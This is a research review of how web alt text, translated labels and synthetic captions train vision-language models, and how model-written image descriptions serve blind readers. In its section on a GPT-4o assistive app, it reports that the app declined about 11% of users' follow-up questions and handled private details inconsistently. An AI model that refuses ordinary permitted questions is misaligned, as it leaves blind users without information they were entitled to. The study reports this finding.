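|---|---|---|---|
| Race and skin tone | Race only when the software is very confident | Skin tone when clearly visible, ethnicity when known and verified | Skin tone when visible and important, race when obvious and known |
| Gender | Never | When clearly performed or verifiable | When evident and verifiable |
| Age | "Baby" and "child", but not "young" | Yes | Yes |
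| Disability | No stated policy | Visible physical disabilities | No stated policy |

Facebook's researchers left gender out because they thought a person's appearance was not enough to establish it. They also worried that a blind user, who can't check a description against the picture, might repeat a mistake and offend someone. But their list of permitted words included "beard" and "jewelry", and many readers will guess a gender from those.

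Cooper Hewitt starts from the principle that a blind visitor should be able to learn whatever a sighted visitor can see. Sina Bahram, who advised both museums, warned that avoiding awkward subjects leads to "implicit censorship". Omission is also misleading when descriptions mention only dark skin, because a blind reader will learn to assume that anyone whose skin color isn't mentioned is white.

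Guessing someone's gender or ethnicity does a different kind of harm, because a wrong label can misrepresent them. Hanley and colleagues point out that people writing descriptions by hand can make the same mistake as software. Even with more accurate software, it would still be unclear whether appearance is a sound basis for assigning these categories and whether the detail matters for a given picture.

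Writers who follow the museums' approach describe everyone's skin tone and name an ethnicity only when it is known, so they don't treat white people as the unspoken default or have to guess anyone's ethnicity. But a model can't easily learn this rule from web labels, because "African-American" looks the same whether it is the person's own description or a stranger's assumption. Some Flickr30K writers used the term for dark-skinned people whether or not the photograph came from the United States.

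People who describe pictures of themselves know whom they are describing. Of Bennett and colleagues' 25 participants, 21 described the pictures they posted. But even for profile pictures, Mott, Tang and Cutrell (2023), in *Accessibility of Profile Pictures*, found mismatches between the alt text sighted people would write and what screen-reader users wanted to know.

### What speakers of different languages mention

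Writers also describe places and objects according to what they know. Van Miltenburg and colleagues give the example of a picture of a man sitting by a pond in the Tuileries Garden in Paris. Three Dutch writers mentioned Paris or one of its landmarks, and one of them named the garden. The German and American writers described a man by a pond or fountain, except for one American who thought the picture showed the Washington Monument. Writers who didn't recognise the place wrote about the man's white sweatshirt instead.

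Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences on a larger scale in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*. They used captions in seven languages for 3,600 photographs from around the world. These captions were also commissioned, not taken from the web, and the writers all worked from the same instructions. The researchers translated the captions into English and used software to list the objects, attributes and relations in each one. They then compared sets of captions in one language with sets in three languages.

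On average, the three-language sets mentioned 46% more objects, 66% more relations and 67% more attributes. According to the paper's table, these figures are averages over all the languages, although its text presents them as the gain from adding French and Chinese captions to an English one. The table lists 3.71 objects for English, French and Chinese together and 2.59 for English alone, a gain of 43%.

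Part of that gain came from the English captions being the sparsest. Japanese captions alone mentioned an average of 3.41 objects. But French and Chinese captions each mentioned fewer than three, so combining languages must have contributed too. Any two languages shared only about 63% of their objects, and the additional objects were often in the background.

Models pick up these habits from the captions they are trained on. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a captioning model separately on captions from each language, all translated into English, and each version best matched new captions from the same language. A model trained only on captions written by English speakers therefore learns what they tend to mention, as well as how they say it.

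### Translating labels from the rest of the web

About a third of the labels in DataComp's pool are in English, but English labels dominate after filtering. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) examines how useful the discarded pairs are. The researchers translated all 128 million labels in one of DataComp's pools into English, applied a data filtering network again, and trained CLIP models on the results. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and on GeoDE, a set of photographs of everyday objects from six regions of the world. The GeoDE score is for the region where the model did worst.

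| Training pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered original labels | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| The same images with translated labels | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| Labels translated first, then filtered | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Filtered original and filtered translated labels together | 33.6% | 72.5% |

Translating the captions before filtering improved the model, while translating them afterwards made it worse. Translating first let the filter recognise good pairs that it had missed in other languages, which changed about a third of the selected images. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the pictures. A Japanese site may show a *kiji*, the national bird of Japan, and even an ordinary stove can look different from one country to another. In a comparison that kept the top 30% of pairs each time, accuracy on GeoDE rose in every region, with the largest gain, 5.5%, in Africa.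 This surprised the researchers because few of the captions were in African languages.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the value of what the foreign writers wrote, because the labels that made the model worse were mostly machine translations into English, and translation software often garbles the fragments people type into alt text. Nguyen and colleagues found that what people write about differs between English and other languages even after translation, which agrees with the results for commissioned captions.

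Many developers translate English captions into the languages they want a model to handle. The result is usable, but a German model trained this way learns to mention what English speakers would. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) reports better results in German and Japanese after changing the content of the captions as well as their language.

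Practice has not moved far in that direction. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built an open dataset of 104 million images. They left out the non-English part of LAION-5B because, they argued, translation covers other languages more reliably than noisy alt text does. Translation may cover the words better, but a translated English label still belongs to a picture from an English-language page, so translation can't supply the pictures that brought most of the gains in the 2024 experiment.

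## Rewriting the labels: synthetic captions and commissioned descriptions

Instead of filtering or translating a web author's text, a developer can discard it and have a model write a new label from the picture, called a synthetic caption. This removes file names and product codes, works for pictures that never had alt text, and lets the developer decide what the label should mention. But models trained only on synthetic captions have been much worse at naming things than models trained on alt text, so several teams now mix synthetic captions with alt text, edit the original text or look for better web labels.

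### Replacing the web label

In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the many good pictures that a CLIP filter discards because of labels like "Image Not Found" or "Italien - Ligurien". They kept the original labels for the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores in DataComp's pool of 128 million. For the other images, they used a captioning model, BLIP2, to write new labels, and kept those that passed the same CLIP-score cut-off. A CLIP model trained on the result scored about 2 percentage points higher on ImageNet than one trained with the best filter DataComp's organisers had found, and 4 points higher on average across 38 tests.

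The gain was much larger for retrieval, in which a model finds the right text for a picture or the right picture for a text. The average score on COCO and Flickr30K was 19.7% with the top 30% of original labels, 38.0% with the mixture, and 41.7% when every image had a synthetic caption. BLIP2's training data included COCO's captions, so part of the gain may come from the new model learning the style of the test captions.

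Another experiment, which compared BLIP2 with a version fine-tuned on COCO, supports this suspicion. The fine-tuned version's captions were much closer to what people write. A CLIP model trained on them did better at retrieval on Flickr30K than one trained on the original BLIP2's captions (54.9% against 50.7%) but worse on ImageNet (22.7% against 28.1%). The fine-tuned version's captions were also more alike. A million of them contained 1.97 million different three-word sequences, compared with 2.72 million for the original's.

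Individually, BLIP2's captions had more words for visible things than web labels, but as a set they were less varied, and this difference grew with the size of the dataset. Adding them to the best filtered data raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points with a pool of 400 million pairs, but by only 1.2 points with 1.28 billion. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the captions aren't varied enough for the larger pool, and that the choice of images matters more there. Their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

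Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, recaptioned all 1.3 billion images in DataComp-1B. Their captioning model joined OpenAI's CLIP image encoder to LLaMA-3, a language model from Meta. They prompted it to be "as descriptive as possible", and the new captions were nearly five times as long as the originals.

One picture was originally labeled "Western Kingbird". Its new label begins "A small, gray and yellow bird with a black beak and black eyes" and goes on to describe the branch and the feathers. Someone who can't see the picture would learn far more about the bird's appearance from the new label, but a model trained on that label couldn't learn the bird's name from it.

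The measurements of label quality are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues report that an ordinary CLIP model rated the old and new labels about equally (50.43 and 49.57), while a version adapted to long texts strongly favoured the new ones (89.91 against 10.09). They treat these figures as similarity scores, but each pair adds up to 100, so the figures look more like the percentage of images for which each label scored higher. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, gave the new labels an average of 4.14 out of 5 and the old ones 3.71. Its instructions were to judge fluency as well as accuracy, so an accurate label such as "Western Kingbird" could lose points for not being a fluent sentence.

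Adding the new labels to training helped with longer and more precise texts. On a test of matching objects with their attributes, a CLIP model's score rose from 57.1% to 66.4%, nearly as large a gain as NegCLIP's special fine-tuning produced. On a test with 1,000 city photographs and long descriptions, the model found the right description 85.0% of the time, up from 53.2%. GPT-4V wrote those descriptions, so the second test favours models trained on machine-written text.

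### Labels for image generators

OpenAI relabelled its data to make its image generator DALL-E 3 follow prompts more closely. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues blame earlier generators' failures on web labels that leave out background objects, positions, numbers, colours and printed words. Their first captioner had learned from web labels and showed the same "reluctance to describe details". They therefore fine-tuned it on a small set of captions about each picture's main subject, and then separately on long descriptions that also covered the background, style and printed text.

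One of their examples is a photograph with the alt text "23 (19 of 30) 1200". The short synthetic caption describes a jar of rhubarb liqueur on pebbles, while the long one describes pieces of rhubarb "waiting to be pickled". Both are more useful than the alt text, but they contradict each other about what is in the jar. A developer with a billion such captions can't check them all.

The researchers trained three image generators on the same pictures: one with the original web labels, one with 95% short synthetic captions, and one with 95% long synthetic captions. Each generator then made 50,000 images from captions it had not trained on, and a CLIP model scored how well the images matched those captions. The generators trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the one trained on original labels when the prompts were original web labels, and much higher when the prompts were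 long synthetic captions. Of the shares of long captions the researchers tested, the highest, 95%, gave the best scores.

DALL-E 3 was trained on 95% synthetic captions. The remaining 5% were meant to protect it from the captioner's quirks. If every caption began with "a", for example, the generator might do badly on prompts that didn't.

Training on long captions created a new mismatch, because most users write short prompts. OpenAI had GPT-4 expand the prompts, so "A bird scaring a scarecrow" became a paragraph with a sunlit field, tattered clothing and a straw hat. Seshadri and colleagues had suggested the opposite, making training captions more like users' prompts. With expansion, a user who asks for "a mechanic" may get whatever kind of mechanic GPT-4 describes, so the default comes partly from the language model instead of from caption writers.

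Whether synthetic captions or web labels are better for training an image generator depends on how people will write their prompts. Li and colleagues trained generators on each and measured how far the generated images, as a group, differed from real photographs, using a distance called FID, for which lower is better. With COCO's short captions as prompts, a generator trained only on web labels scored 32.5 and one trained only on synthetic captions scored 37.6. With long synthetic captions as prompts, the generator trained on synthetic captions did better, scoring 27.8 against 36.2. Betker and colleagues conclude that synthetic captions have "no downside" for training image generators, but Li and colleagues found one when the prompts were short.

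### Mixing old and new labels

For contrastive models, the case for keeping some web labels is much stronger. Li and colleagues trained CLIP models by pairing each image with its original label some of the time and its synthetic caption the rest of the time. In *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, Lai, Saveris and colleagues (2024) did similar experiments at Apple with about 300 million images. Their captioner wrote short captions of 10 to 15 tokens, longer ones of 40 to 60, and "fusion" captions, which are about as long as the longer ones but include information from the alt text.

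The retrieval column in this table is the average of the four scores that each paper gives for COCO and Flickr30K.

| Training labels | ImageNet | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Li and colleagues** | | |
| Web labels only | 69.7% | 60.6% |
| 80% web labels, 20% synthetic | 69.2% | 64.0% |
| 40% web labels, 60% synthetic | 66.7% | 65.1% |
| 10% web labels, 90% synthetic | 58.4% | 62.7% |
| Synthetic only | 36.0% | 53.7% |
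| **Lai and colleagues** | | |
| Alt text only | 65.7% | 59.6% |
| Short synthetic only | 49.1% | 60.0% |
| Longer synthetic only | 27.3% | 54.2% |
| Fusion captions only | 39.0% | 59.0% |
| Alt text and short synthetic | 66.6% | 70.8% |
| Alt text and all synthetic types | 64.9% | 72.8% |

In both studies, synthetic captions alone cut ImageNet accuracy drastically, and a mixture of synthetic and web captions gave the best retrieval. Only the Apple study found a mixture that also beat web captions alone on ImageNet, by less than a point, and no single mixture was best at both tasks.

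Lai and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to lost variety. In a sample of 17,500 images, the alt texts named a wider range of things than the synthetic captions did. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include many breeds of dog and species of bird, and a model can't identify the breed in a photograph if its training captions only used the word "dog". Lai and colleagues also suggest that caption length contributes, because the test uses short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and the model has trained on paragraphs.

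Their results support both explanations. The short captions were about as long as ordinary alt text, yet accuracy fell by 16.6 points, so length can't explain the whole drop. The longer captions contained more information than the short ones but did far worse, so length or style must matter too. The fusion captions give the most direct evidence about names. They were about as long as the longer captions, and adding information from the alt text raised accuracy from 27.3% to 39.0%.

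The models had learned more from the images than these scores suggest. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on the image embeddings, using ImageNet's own labels, the model trained on longer captions reached 75.7%, close to the 78.3% of the model trained on alt text. Its image encoder could evidently tell most of the categories apart, but the model had not learned to match them to their names.

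Replacing only 90% of the web labels did much less harm than replacing all of them. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the last 10% won back two thirds of the lost accuracy (22.4 of 33.7 points). The formula for the ideal contrastive score helps to explain why. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of labels comes from web authors, who write text $t$ with probability $p_w$, and the rest comes from a captioner, which writes it with probability $p_c$. The ideal score is then, up to a constant, the logarithm of

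$$\frac{\lambda\, p_w(t \mid i) + (1-\lambda)\, p_c(t \mid i)}{\lambda\, p_w(t) + (1-\lambda)\, p_c(t)}$$

If the captioner never writes "Western Kingbird", both of the captioner's terms are zero for that text. The $\lambda$ then cancels, leaving $p_w(t \mid i)/p_w(t)$, the same ratio as for web labels alone. A model that learned perfectly would therefore score the name equally well with any mixture that included some web labels. A smaller share of web labels only means fewer examples to learn from, and 10% of Li and colleagues' training run was still about 270 million labels. When $\lambda$ is zero, the name never occurs and the ratio is undefined, so training doesn't connect the name with the bird.

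The best recipe differed for other kinds of model. Lai and colleagues trained an image generator and tested whether its pictures matched the objects, numbers, colours and positions specified in short prompts. The generator scored 62.3 when trained on alt text, 59.1 on longer synthetic captions and 67.4 on both. Most of the gain came from counting, which rose from 58.3 to 68.9, and from giving each object the right colour. The score for position rose only from 17.4 to 21.4.

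The choice of label mattered much less for a small generative model that answers questions about images. After the same fine-tuning, the average score was 57.6 with alt text, 58.7 with dense captions of over 100 tokens, and 58.2 with both. Dense captions scored highest even though the researchers expected them to contain the most invented details. Differences this small could be partly luck, but they fit the idea that later training can make up for much of what the earlier labels lack.

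### Editing the alt text

The person who posts a picture often knows something about it that a stranger couldn't tell by looking. In *Altogether*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a photograph with the alt text "common iguana, 06/01/2004". Someone describing it from scratch might only write "lizard". The team therefore paid annotators to correct and extend the existing alt text instead of writing new descriptions.

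Annotators from two companies edited the descriptions in two rounds, revising each other's work. One photograph began with the alt text "Vintage 1992 University of Miami Hurricanes Orange Bowl T-shirt". The first annotator described a green T-shirt with a straight hem, made of thick, soft fabric, on a yellow background. This added the colours but dropped the team, the event and the year, and the softness of the fabric can't be seen in a photograph. The second annotator restored the full name, removed the claim about softness, and kept the colours and background.

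The annotators edited labels for about 23,000 images, most of them from Wikipedia. The average length rose from 13 words to 82 after the first edit and 83 after the second. The team then trained a small captioning model to do the same job, giving it both the picture and its alt text. They kept the model small partly for speed. On one graphics processor of the type they used, it would label a billion images in about 740 days, compared with about 4,450 days for a captioner with a 13-billion-parameter language model.

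The researchers tested the captioner by changing a picture's alt text. For a photograph of a great gray owl with no alt text, it wrote "Northern Saw-whet Owl", which is a different species. When the alt text gave the right name, the captioner used it. When the alt text was "a bird and a dog", the captioner did not add a dog to the caption, but it named the wrong owl species again.

The captioner did not always handle wrong alt text so well. On 500 test images, its captions had an average CLIP score of 33.3 with the correct alt text and 32.4 with none. With alt text from a randomly chosen image, the score fell to 29.4, so the captioner must often have copied things that weren't in the picture. On the web, some alt text comes from a template or describes a neighbouring image, so editing it can produce a worse caption than working from the image alone.

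Xu and colleagues used the captioner to relabel 5 billion images and trained CLIP models on the results.

| Training labels | ImageNet | Average of 26 recognition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, written without the alt text | 39.8% | 44.5% |
| Synthetic, edited from the alt text | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| Alt text only | 68.1% | 59.3% |
| 85% alt text, 15% edited captions | 68.2% | 60.4% |

Editing the alt text recovered 13 of the 28 points that the model lost on ImageNet when captions were written without using it, but raw alt text on its own was still much better. The researchers suspect that their captioner was too small to carry over everything in the alt text, and they think the annotators were too cautious. An annotator would probably delete "$18/night room" because the price isn't visible, but cheap rooms tend to look different from expensive ones, so a model could have learned something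 from the price. Unlike the random prices in the banana example, real prices are often related to what a picture shows.

For image generation, the best share of edited captions was close to 100%. The paper argues that DALL-E 3 therefore didn't need to keep 5% of its original captions. The evidence for this is thin, since the paper's generators had the same CLIP score (29.8) with 95% and 100% edited captions. Still, the best share for generation was far higher than the 15% that worked best for CLIP. A generator has to learn what each word in a long prompt should look like, while a recognition test only requires CLIP to match a picture with one name, which may be rare.

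### Paying people for descriptions

The annotators who edited alt text for Altogether had detailed instructions that differ a good deal from web authors' habits. They had to describe the main subject first, then other objects and the background, and copy out any readable words. They also had to give positions from the viewer's point of view and count objects of the same kind up to ten. They could write "many" for anything beyond ten, which is roughly where web authors also stop counting.

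The rules about people were much stricter. Annotators could not mention anyone's skin colour, hair colour, facial expression, religion, health or disability, or add names. Rules like these reduce the risk of guessing wrongly about a stranger and may protect privacy. They also exclude details that blind people asked for in interviews, such as facial expressions, and a captioner trained on the edited labels learns to leave those details out too.

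The Allen Institute for AI collected new descriptions of about 700,000 images for PixMo, the dataset behind its Molmo models, by asking people to speak instead of type. People say more in a minute than they are willing to type, and a recording makes it harder to paste in a chatbot's answer. Annotators talked about each picture for 60 to 90 seconds, guided by questions about the objects, their number and positions, any printed words, and the background. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned the transcripts into captions.

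That is about 30 times as many images as the Altogether annotators edited, but DataComp-1B has about 2,000 times more than that. Developers can't pay people to describe every picture on the web, so they mostly use commissioned text to train a captioner or for a later stage of training. The instructions given to annotators can then affect the captions of many images the annotators never saw. Altogether's rules for 23,000 images shaped the labels that its captioner wrote for 5 billion.

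### Searching for better web labels

A developer who wants names can also look for web labels that contain them. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (Ging, Walter and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. The University of Freiburg team collected 135,000 kinds of visible thing from Wikidata, a public database of facts such as "a dog is a kind of pet", and WordNet, a dictionary organised in a similar way. They left out individual people and places. For the more popular kinds, they used language models to suggest attributes and turn them into search phrases such as "porous rock" and "wolf in the snow".

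The team entered 416,000 queries into image search engines, mostly Bing, and collected the alt text from the pages where the pictures appeared. The searches cost about $10,000 and produced 33 million images with 45 million alt texts. There are more texts than images because the team kept every different alt text when copies of a picture appeared on several pages.

They used no CLIP filter and relied on the search engines to find pictures that matched the query. Since search engines rely partly on alt text, this method probably favours pages written to be found through search. That is an advantage for this purpose, because an author who wants people to find a picture of a kohlrabi has good reason to write "kohlrabi".

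A CLIP model trained on this dataset, EntityNet, scored 61.5% on ImageNet. OpenAI's model of the same design scored 63.4% after training on 400 million pairs with about 22 times as much computation. On a test with photographs of 10,000 species, the EntityNet model scored 26.1% and OpenAI's scored 7.4%. The EntityNet model was worse at retrieval (37.2% against 49.6%), which depends more on whole scenes than on names.

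The researchers also had the search phrase for each picture, and other names and a short definition from the database ("species of big cat" for a tiger). They compared training on these texts with training on alt text.

| Training text | ImageNet | Retrieval | 10,000 species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text only | 59.1% | 38.3% | 22.9% |
| Half alt text, half database text | 61.5% | 37.2% | 26.1% |
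| Database text only | 55.7% | 13.5% | 24.2% |

The database text names things reliably but doesn't describe particular pictures, and without alt text the model could hardly do retrieval. Ging and colleagues conclude that better retrieval would require better alt text. Their method also works only where someone has compiled a suitable database and made the pictures searchable. Hospitals, for example, have many images with written reports, but no public search engine covers them.

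### Whose purpose the new labels serve

By 2026, developers of image generators routinely used synthetic captions. For MONET, an open dataset of 104 million images, Aubin and colleagues used four captioning models because they worried that a single one would give all the captions the same style. One model writes short captions like the prompts people type, and the other three write long descriptions. Captioning took about 79% of the dataset's 175,000 hours of processor time. It also let the team include 8 million Flickr photographs that had no captions, which a developer relying on web labels would have had to leave out. About 13% of the images in the dataset are also synthetic, generated by other models from text prompts.

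Their evidence for using several captioners is mixed. They relabelled ImageNet with four captioners, then trained an image generator on each set of captions and a fifth on a mixture. The mixture gave the best match between prompts and images but the worst FID, 8.0 against 5.2 for the best single captioner. The test prompts came equally from all four captioners, which should have favoured the mixture.

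Raw alt text is still clearly useful in contrastive training, where every experiment above got its best recognition scores when it made up a substantial share of the captions. Image generators seem to need little or none, if someone rewrites the prompts to match the training captions. For assistants that answer questions, Apple's results suggest that either raw or rewritten captions will do for the first stage of training.

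Rewriting a label also replaces the web author's purpose with that of whoever instructs the captioner, and the captioner's usual style affects the result. In one of OpenAI's examples, the alt text for a picture of a bathtub advertises a plumbing shop. The long synthetic caption leaves out the shop's name but calls the bathroom "luxurious" and says that the lamps add "a touch of sophistication". It still reads like an advertisement, although the captioner wasn't instructed to write one. Altogether instructed annotators to delete sentences about mood, so its label for the same picture would be plainer.

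None of these captioners receives the page around the picture, so the gazebo photograph would get the same synthetic caption in both Wikipedia articles. Aubin and colleagues also did not prompt their captioners specifically for counts, colours or positions, and they list such details as future work. When a prompt calls only for more description, the details included depend on the captioner.

A captioner's mistakes are also more uniform than those of millions of web authors, so they are less likely to average out. The model that relabelled DataComp-1B was trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, in which Kamath and colleagues found left-right errors, and it could have repeated any errors it learned there across a billion labels.

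## When the models write alt text for blind readers

A model can learn from a billion labels even if many are wrong, but a blind reader usually has only one description of a picture and can't check it against the picture. Alt text officially exists to provide that description, so having models write it is a fairly direct test of what they have learned from alt text, although recent models have learned from much else too.

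### Trusting a wrong caption

Facebook was already generating alt text in the 2010s. *Automatic Alt-text* (2017) describes the system, which listed the faces, objects and themes it detected in photos, and reports a two-week field study with about 9,000 users of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader.

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2016), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with captions by Microsoft's software. Four captions were completely wrong and four others lacked important information. Participants tended to believe the captions even though the researchers had warned them about errors. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people "may say our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption began with a warning of low confidence and then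 described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant made sense of this by imagining an old man on the skateboard. She had said that she only half trusted the captions and always checked a photo with someone before sharing it, yet she would probably have retweeted this one.

The researchers then tested the wording of the warnings on 100 blind or visually impaired Twitter users. Some participants got captions that gave the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), while others got the chance of being wrong. When a caption clashed with its tweet, people who had been told the chance of error trusted it less, averaging 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the other group. The wording made no significant difference to trust in the captions overall.

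Warnings about error also made captions that suited their tweets seem more helpful. MacLeod and colleagues call this pattern "ideal", but two of the four captions in that group were wrong. One described two otters as a bear in a tweet about wildlife photos, and the other described pasta with pesto as broccoli in a tweet about food. Because both captions fitted their tweets, only the software's stated confidence could make a reader doubt them, and that confidence was unreliable. It was 25% for the bear, but 94% for the broccoli and 98% for a caption that described an alligator on a golf course as a horse.

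### Good first descriptions, worse answers

Newer models make far fewer errors of this kind. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues built an app on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 20 blind and low-vision people used it for two weeks in late 2024. Participants photographed whatever they wanted to know about, received a one-sentence description, and could then ask questions. The researchers collected 551 of these uses and found no invented details in 91.8% of the first descriptions.

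Answers to follow-up questions were much worse. False information appeared in 22.2% of them, and the app declined to answer another 10.8% of questions. For questions about text and graphics, the error rate was 34.6%. Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. The app was also inconsistent about private information, refusing to read names and addresses to some people while reading salary details to others.

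One likely reason for the gap is that a one-sentence description can mention any details, whereas a question requires a particular one. The scoring also favoured the descriptions, because it counted invented details but not omissions. "A bottle of medicine on a table" would get full marks even if the user needed the dose. Participants asked follow-up questions in 68% of uses, though the researchers had kept the first description short partly to encourage such questions. One participant wrote that getting all the information felt "like pulling teeth".

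Participants rated the app 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.76 for trust. In the team's earlier study of an app with an older captioning model, satisfaction averaged 2.76. Only 32% of that model's descriptions got the top mark for accuracy, but in that study the top mark meant that a description matched how a person would describe the scene, so the 32% isn't directly comparable with 91.8%.

The ratings can only reflect errors that people noticed. Users often gave low scores when they could tell that something was wrong, such as when a misread seat number caused confusion while boarding a plane. All 20 participants had used similar apps before, and beginners might notice less. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), 15 screen-reader users rated the reliability of model-written descriptions at 4.56 out of 7, and the more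 experienced users knew more about the typical errors.

Omission was also the most common complaint when *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people about captions for household products. On a six-point frequency scale, accurate captions that lacked critical information averaged 3.82, inaccurate captions 3.24 and completely invented ones 2.66. One respondent's app called a product "beans" without giving the type, and another's could not tell pork chops from neck bones. A missing detail is easier for a blind user to notice than a false one, so the survey probably understates how often captions were wrong. More than half of respondents said they rarely or never checked captions with a sighted person, and over 45% said they would mostly use AI alone to read a medicine label.

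### Photographs taken by blind people

People usually publish their better photographs, so web training data contain few pictures of a product half out of the frame. Blind people's photographs are more often blurred, tilted or badly framed, because the photographer can't check them by eye.

*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on two datasets of photographs taken by blind people and two standard datasets from the web. Accuracy was 15.0 percentage points lower on the blind people's photographs. The gap ranged from 6.7 points to 22.8, depending on the model. Larger models had smaller gaps, but the models with the smallest and largest gaps also differed in training data, so comparing them doesn't show how much size alone helped.

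Accuracy depends on the type of object as well as picture quality. In one of the datasets, which contains blind people's recordings of objects, the models correctly identified 58.9% of ordinary objects but 36.5% of those used only by disabled people. In cluttered scenes, the figures were 50.9% and 22.6%. Blind people recorded both groups of objects, so who held the camera can't explain the difference. Sparse web labels could explain it, because a model can only learn the name of a braille device from pages that show one and name it, but these accuracy figures don't test that explanation.

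Garg and colleagues ran a newer test with generative models. They selected 1,859 photographs of household products from VizWiz, a collection of pictures taken by blind people, and asked four models to identify the product, brand and variety. The table shows the percentage of captions that got all three right.

| Model | No quality problems | One or more problems | Several problems |
|---|---|---|---|
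| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

People could still identify the products in the flawed photographs. Garg and colleagues used only pictures that most of VizWiz's crowd workers had been able to caption, and dropped any whose product they could not identify themselves. Molmo and Llama did almost equally well on clean pictures, but Molmo did much worse than Llama on pictures whose only fault was rotation (34.5% against 70.9%), so a test on good photographs alone would not have shown the difference. The researchers suspect that the models were trained mostly on sharp images, but they didn't examine the training data.

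The researchers also had to write their own reference answers, because the crowd workers' captions varied in detail and in whether they named the product correctly. They couldn't rely on automatic caption scores instead, because a fluent caption can score well even if it names the wrong product. Molmo, for example, identified a carton of "O Organics" almond milk as "Horizon Organic", a different brand.

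### Whether the page helps

A publishing tool or browser can give the model the page as well as the picture. *Seeing History Unseen* (Mähr and Twente, 2025) reports that blind and low-vision participants in a 2024 study by Mohanbabu and Pavel preferred descriptions written with the page's context, rating them higher for quality, plausibility, and how easily they could imagine the picture. Greater plausibility helps when the description is right, but a wrong description that fits the page lacks the mismatch that made some of MacLeod and colleagues' participants suspicious.

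Mähr and Twente's study used images without alt text from a website on the history of Basel. They gave four inexpensive models 20 of the images, each with its title, description, date and other catalogue information. The models wrote 80 alt texts in German, at an average cost of less than half a US cent each. Twenty-one humanities scholars then ranked the four texts for each image. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini came first most often (132 of 420 rankings), but the differences between models were not statistically significant.

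The researchers then checked some of the highest-ranked texts and found serious errors:

- *A leaflet from a women's group:* the text described two people walking down a staircase, but they were walking up. Fourteen of the 21 scholars had ranked it first.
- *An antisemitic caricature from 1898:* the text correctly called the drawing antisemitic, but then used "rich Jew" as if it were a neutral description of one figure. Mähr and Twente think the phrase came from the catalogue entry or from biased training data.
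- *A chart of stadium attendance:* the text described the trend for football matches but not the one for concerts.

The prompt may be partly to blame for the chart's alt text, because it asked for a chart's central message or its variables in at most 400 characters. The leaflet's alt text broke another instruction by repeating the item's title and year, which a screen-reader user would probably hear twice. The caricature's alt text shows that a model given catalogue information can copy its wording as well as its facts. Mähr and Twente say that this information made the texts more specific and reduced invented details, but the rankings can't confirm this because they included no texts written without it.

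The scholars' instructions covered brevity, choice of visual features and useful context, but did not make accuracy a main criterion. Mähr and Twente chose the scholars for their knowledge of the humanities, and call the lack of blind readers' views a crucial gap. The rankings therefore show which texts looked like good alt text to experts, evidently including some that would mislead the people who rely on alt text.

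Droutsas, Spyridonis and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging human insight and automation*, trained models on alt text that people had written for a stated context. In their online game, 125 players wrote or rated alt text for pictures with randomly generated contexts, such as a link on a social media page meant to inform. The players produced 1,208 texts. The researchers report that context-aware training significantly improved people's ratings of the models' alt text. But in the user study of their first model, both versions received the context, and only one had been trained on the players' texts and ratings. The study therefore measures the benefit of training on alt text written for the purpose more than the benefit of context.

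*A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* reviewed 20 studies of AI descriptions for scientific and technical images and found a shortage of datasets designed with blind users. Many of the studies relied on measures of word overlap with a reference text, which are poor measures of usefulness or trust.

### Cleaning the labels for Firefox

In *All I Want for Christmas is a Better Alt Text* (2025), Mozilla engineer Tarek Ziadé describes a small practical attempt to fit labels to this purpose. He built the backend for a Firefox feature that protects privacy by writing alt text on the user's device. The feature's language model had to be under 200 MB, and Mozilla first used the feature in the browser's PDF viewer.

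Paid workers had written the training captions, which came from Flickr30K and COCO. The captions contained familiar assumptions, such as that skateboarders are men and nurses are women. Ziadé had GPT-4o rewrite them without demographic details that the picture did not require. The table shows the share of Flickr30K captions that mentioned each attribute.

| Attribute | Original captions | Rewritten captions |
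|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67% | 0% |
| Race or ethnicity | 27% | 1% |
| Age | 19% | 17% |
| Nationality | 1% | 0% |

A model trained on the new captions is unlikely to guess a stranger's gender. But it won't learn to mention gender when the picture or page makes it clear either. Many of the screen-reader users Bennett and colleagues interviewed wanted to hear more about people's appearance. Facebook similarly kept gender out of its automatic alt text.

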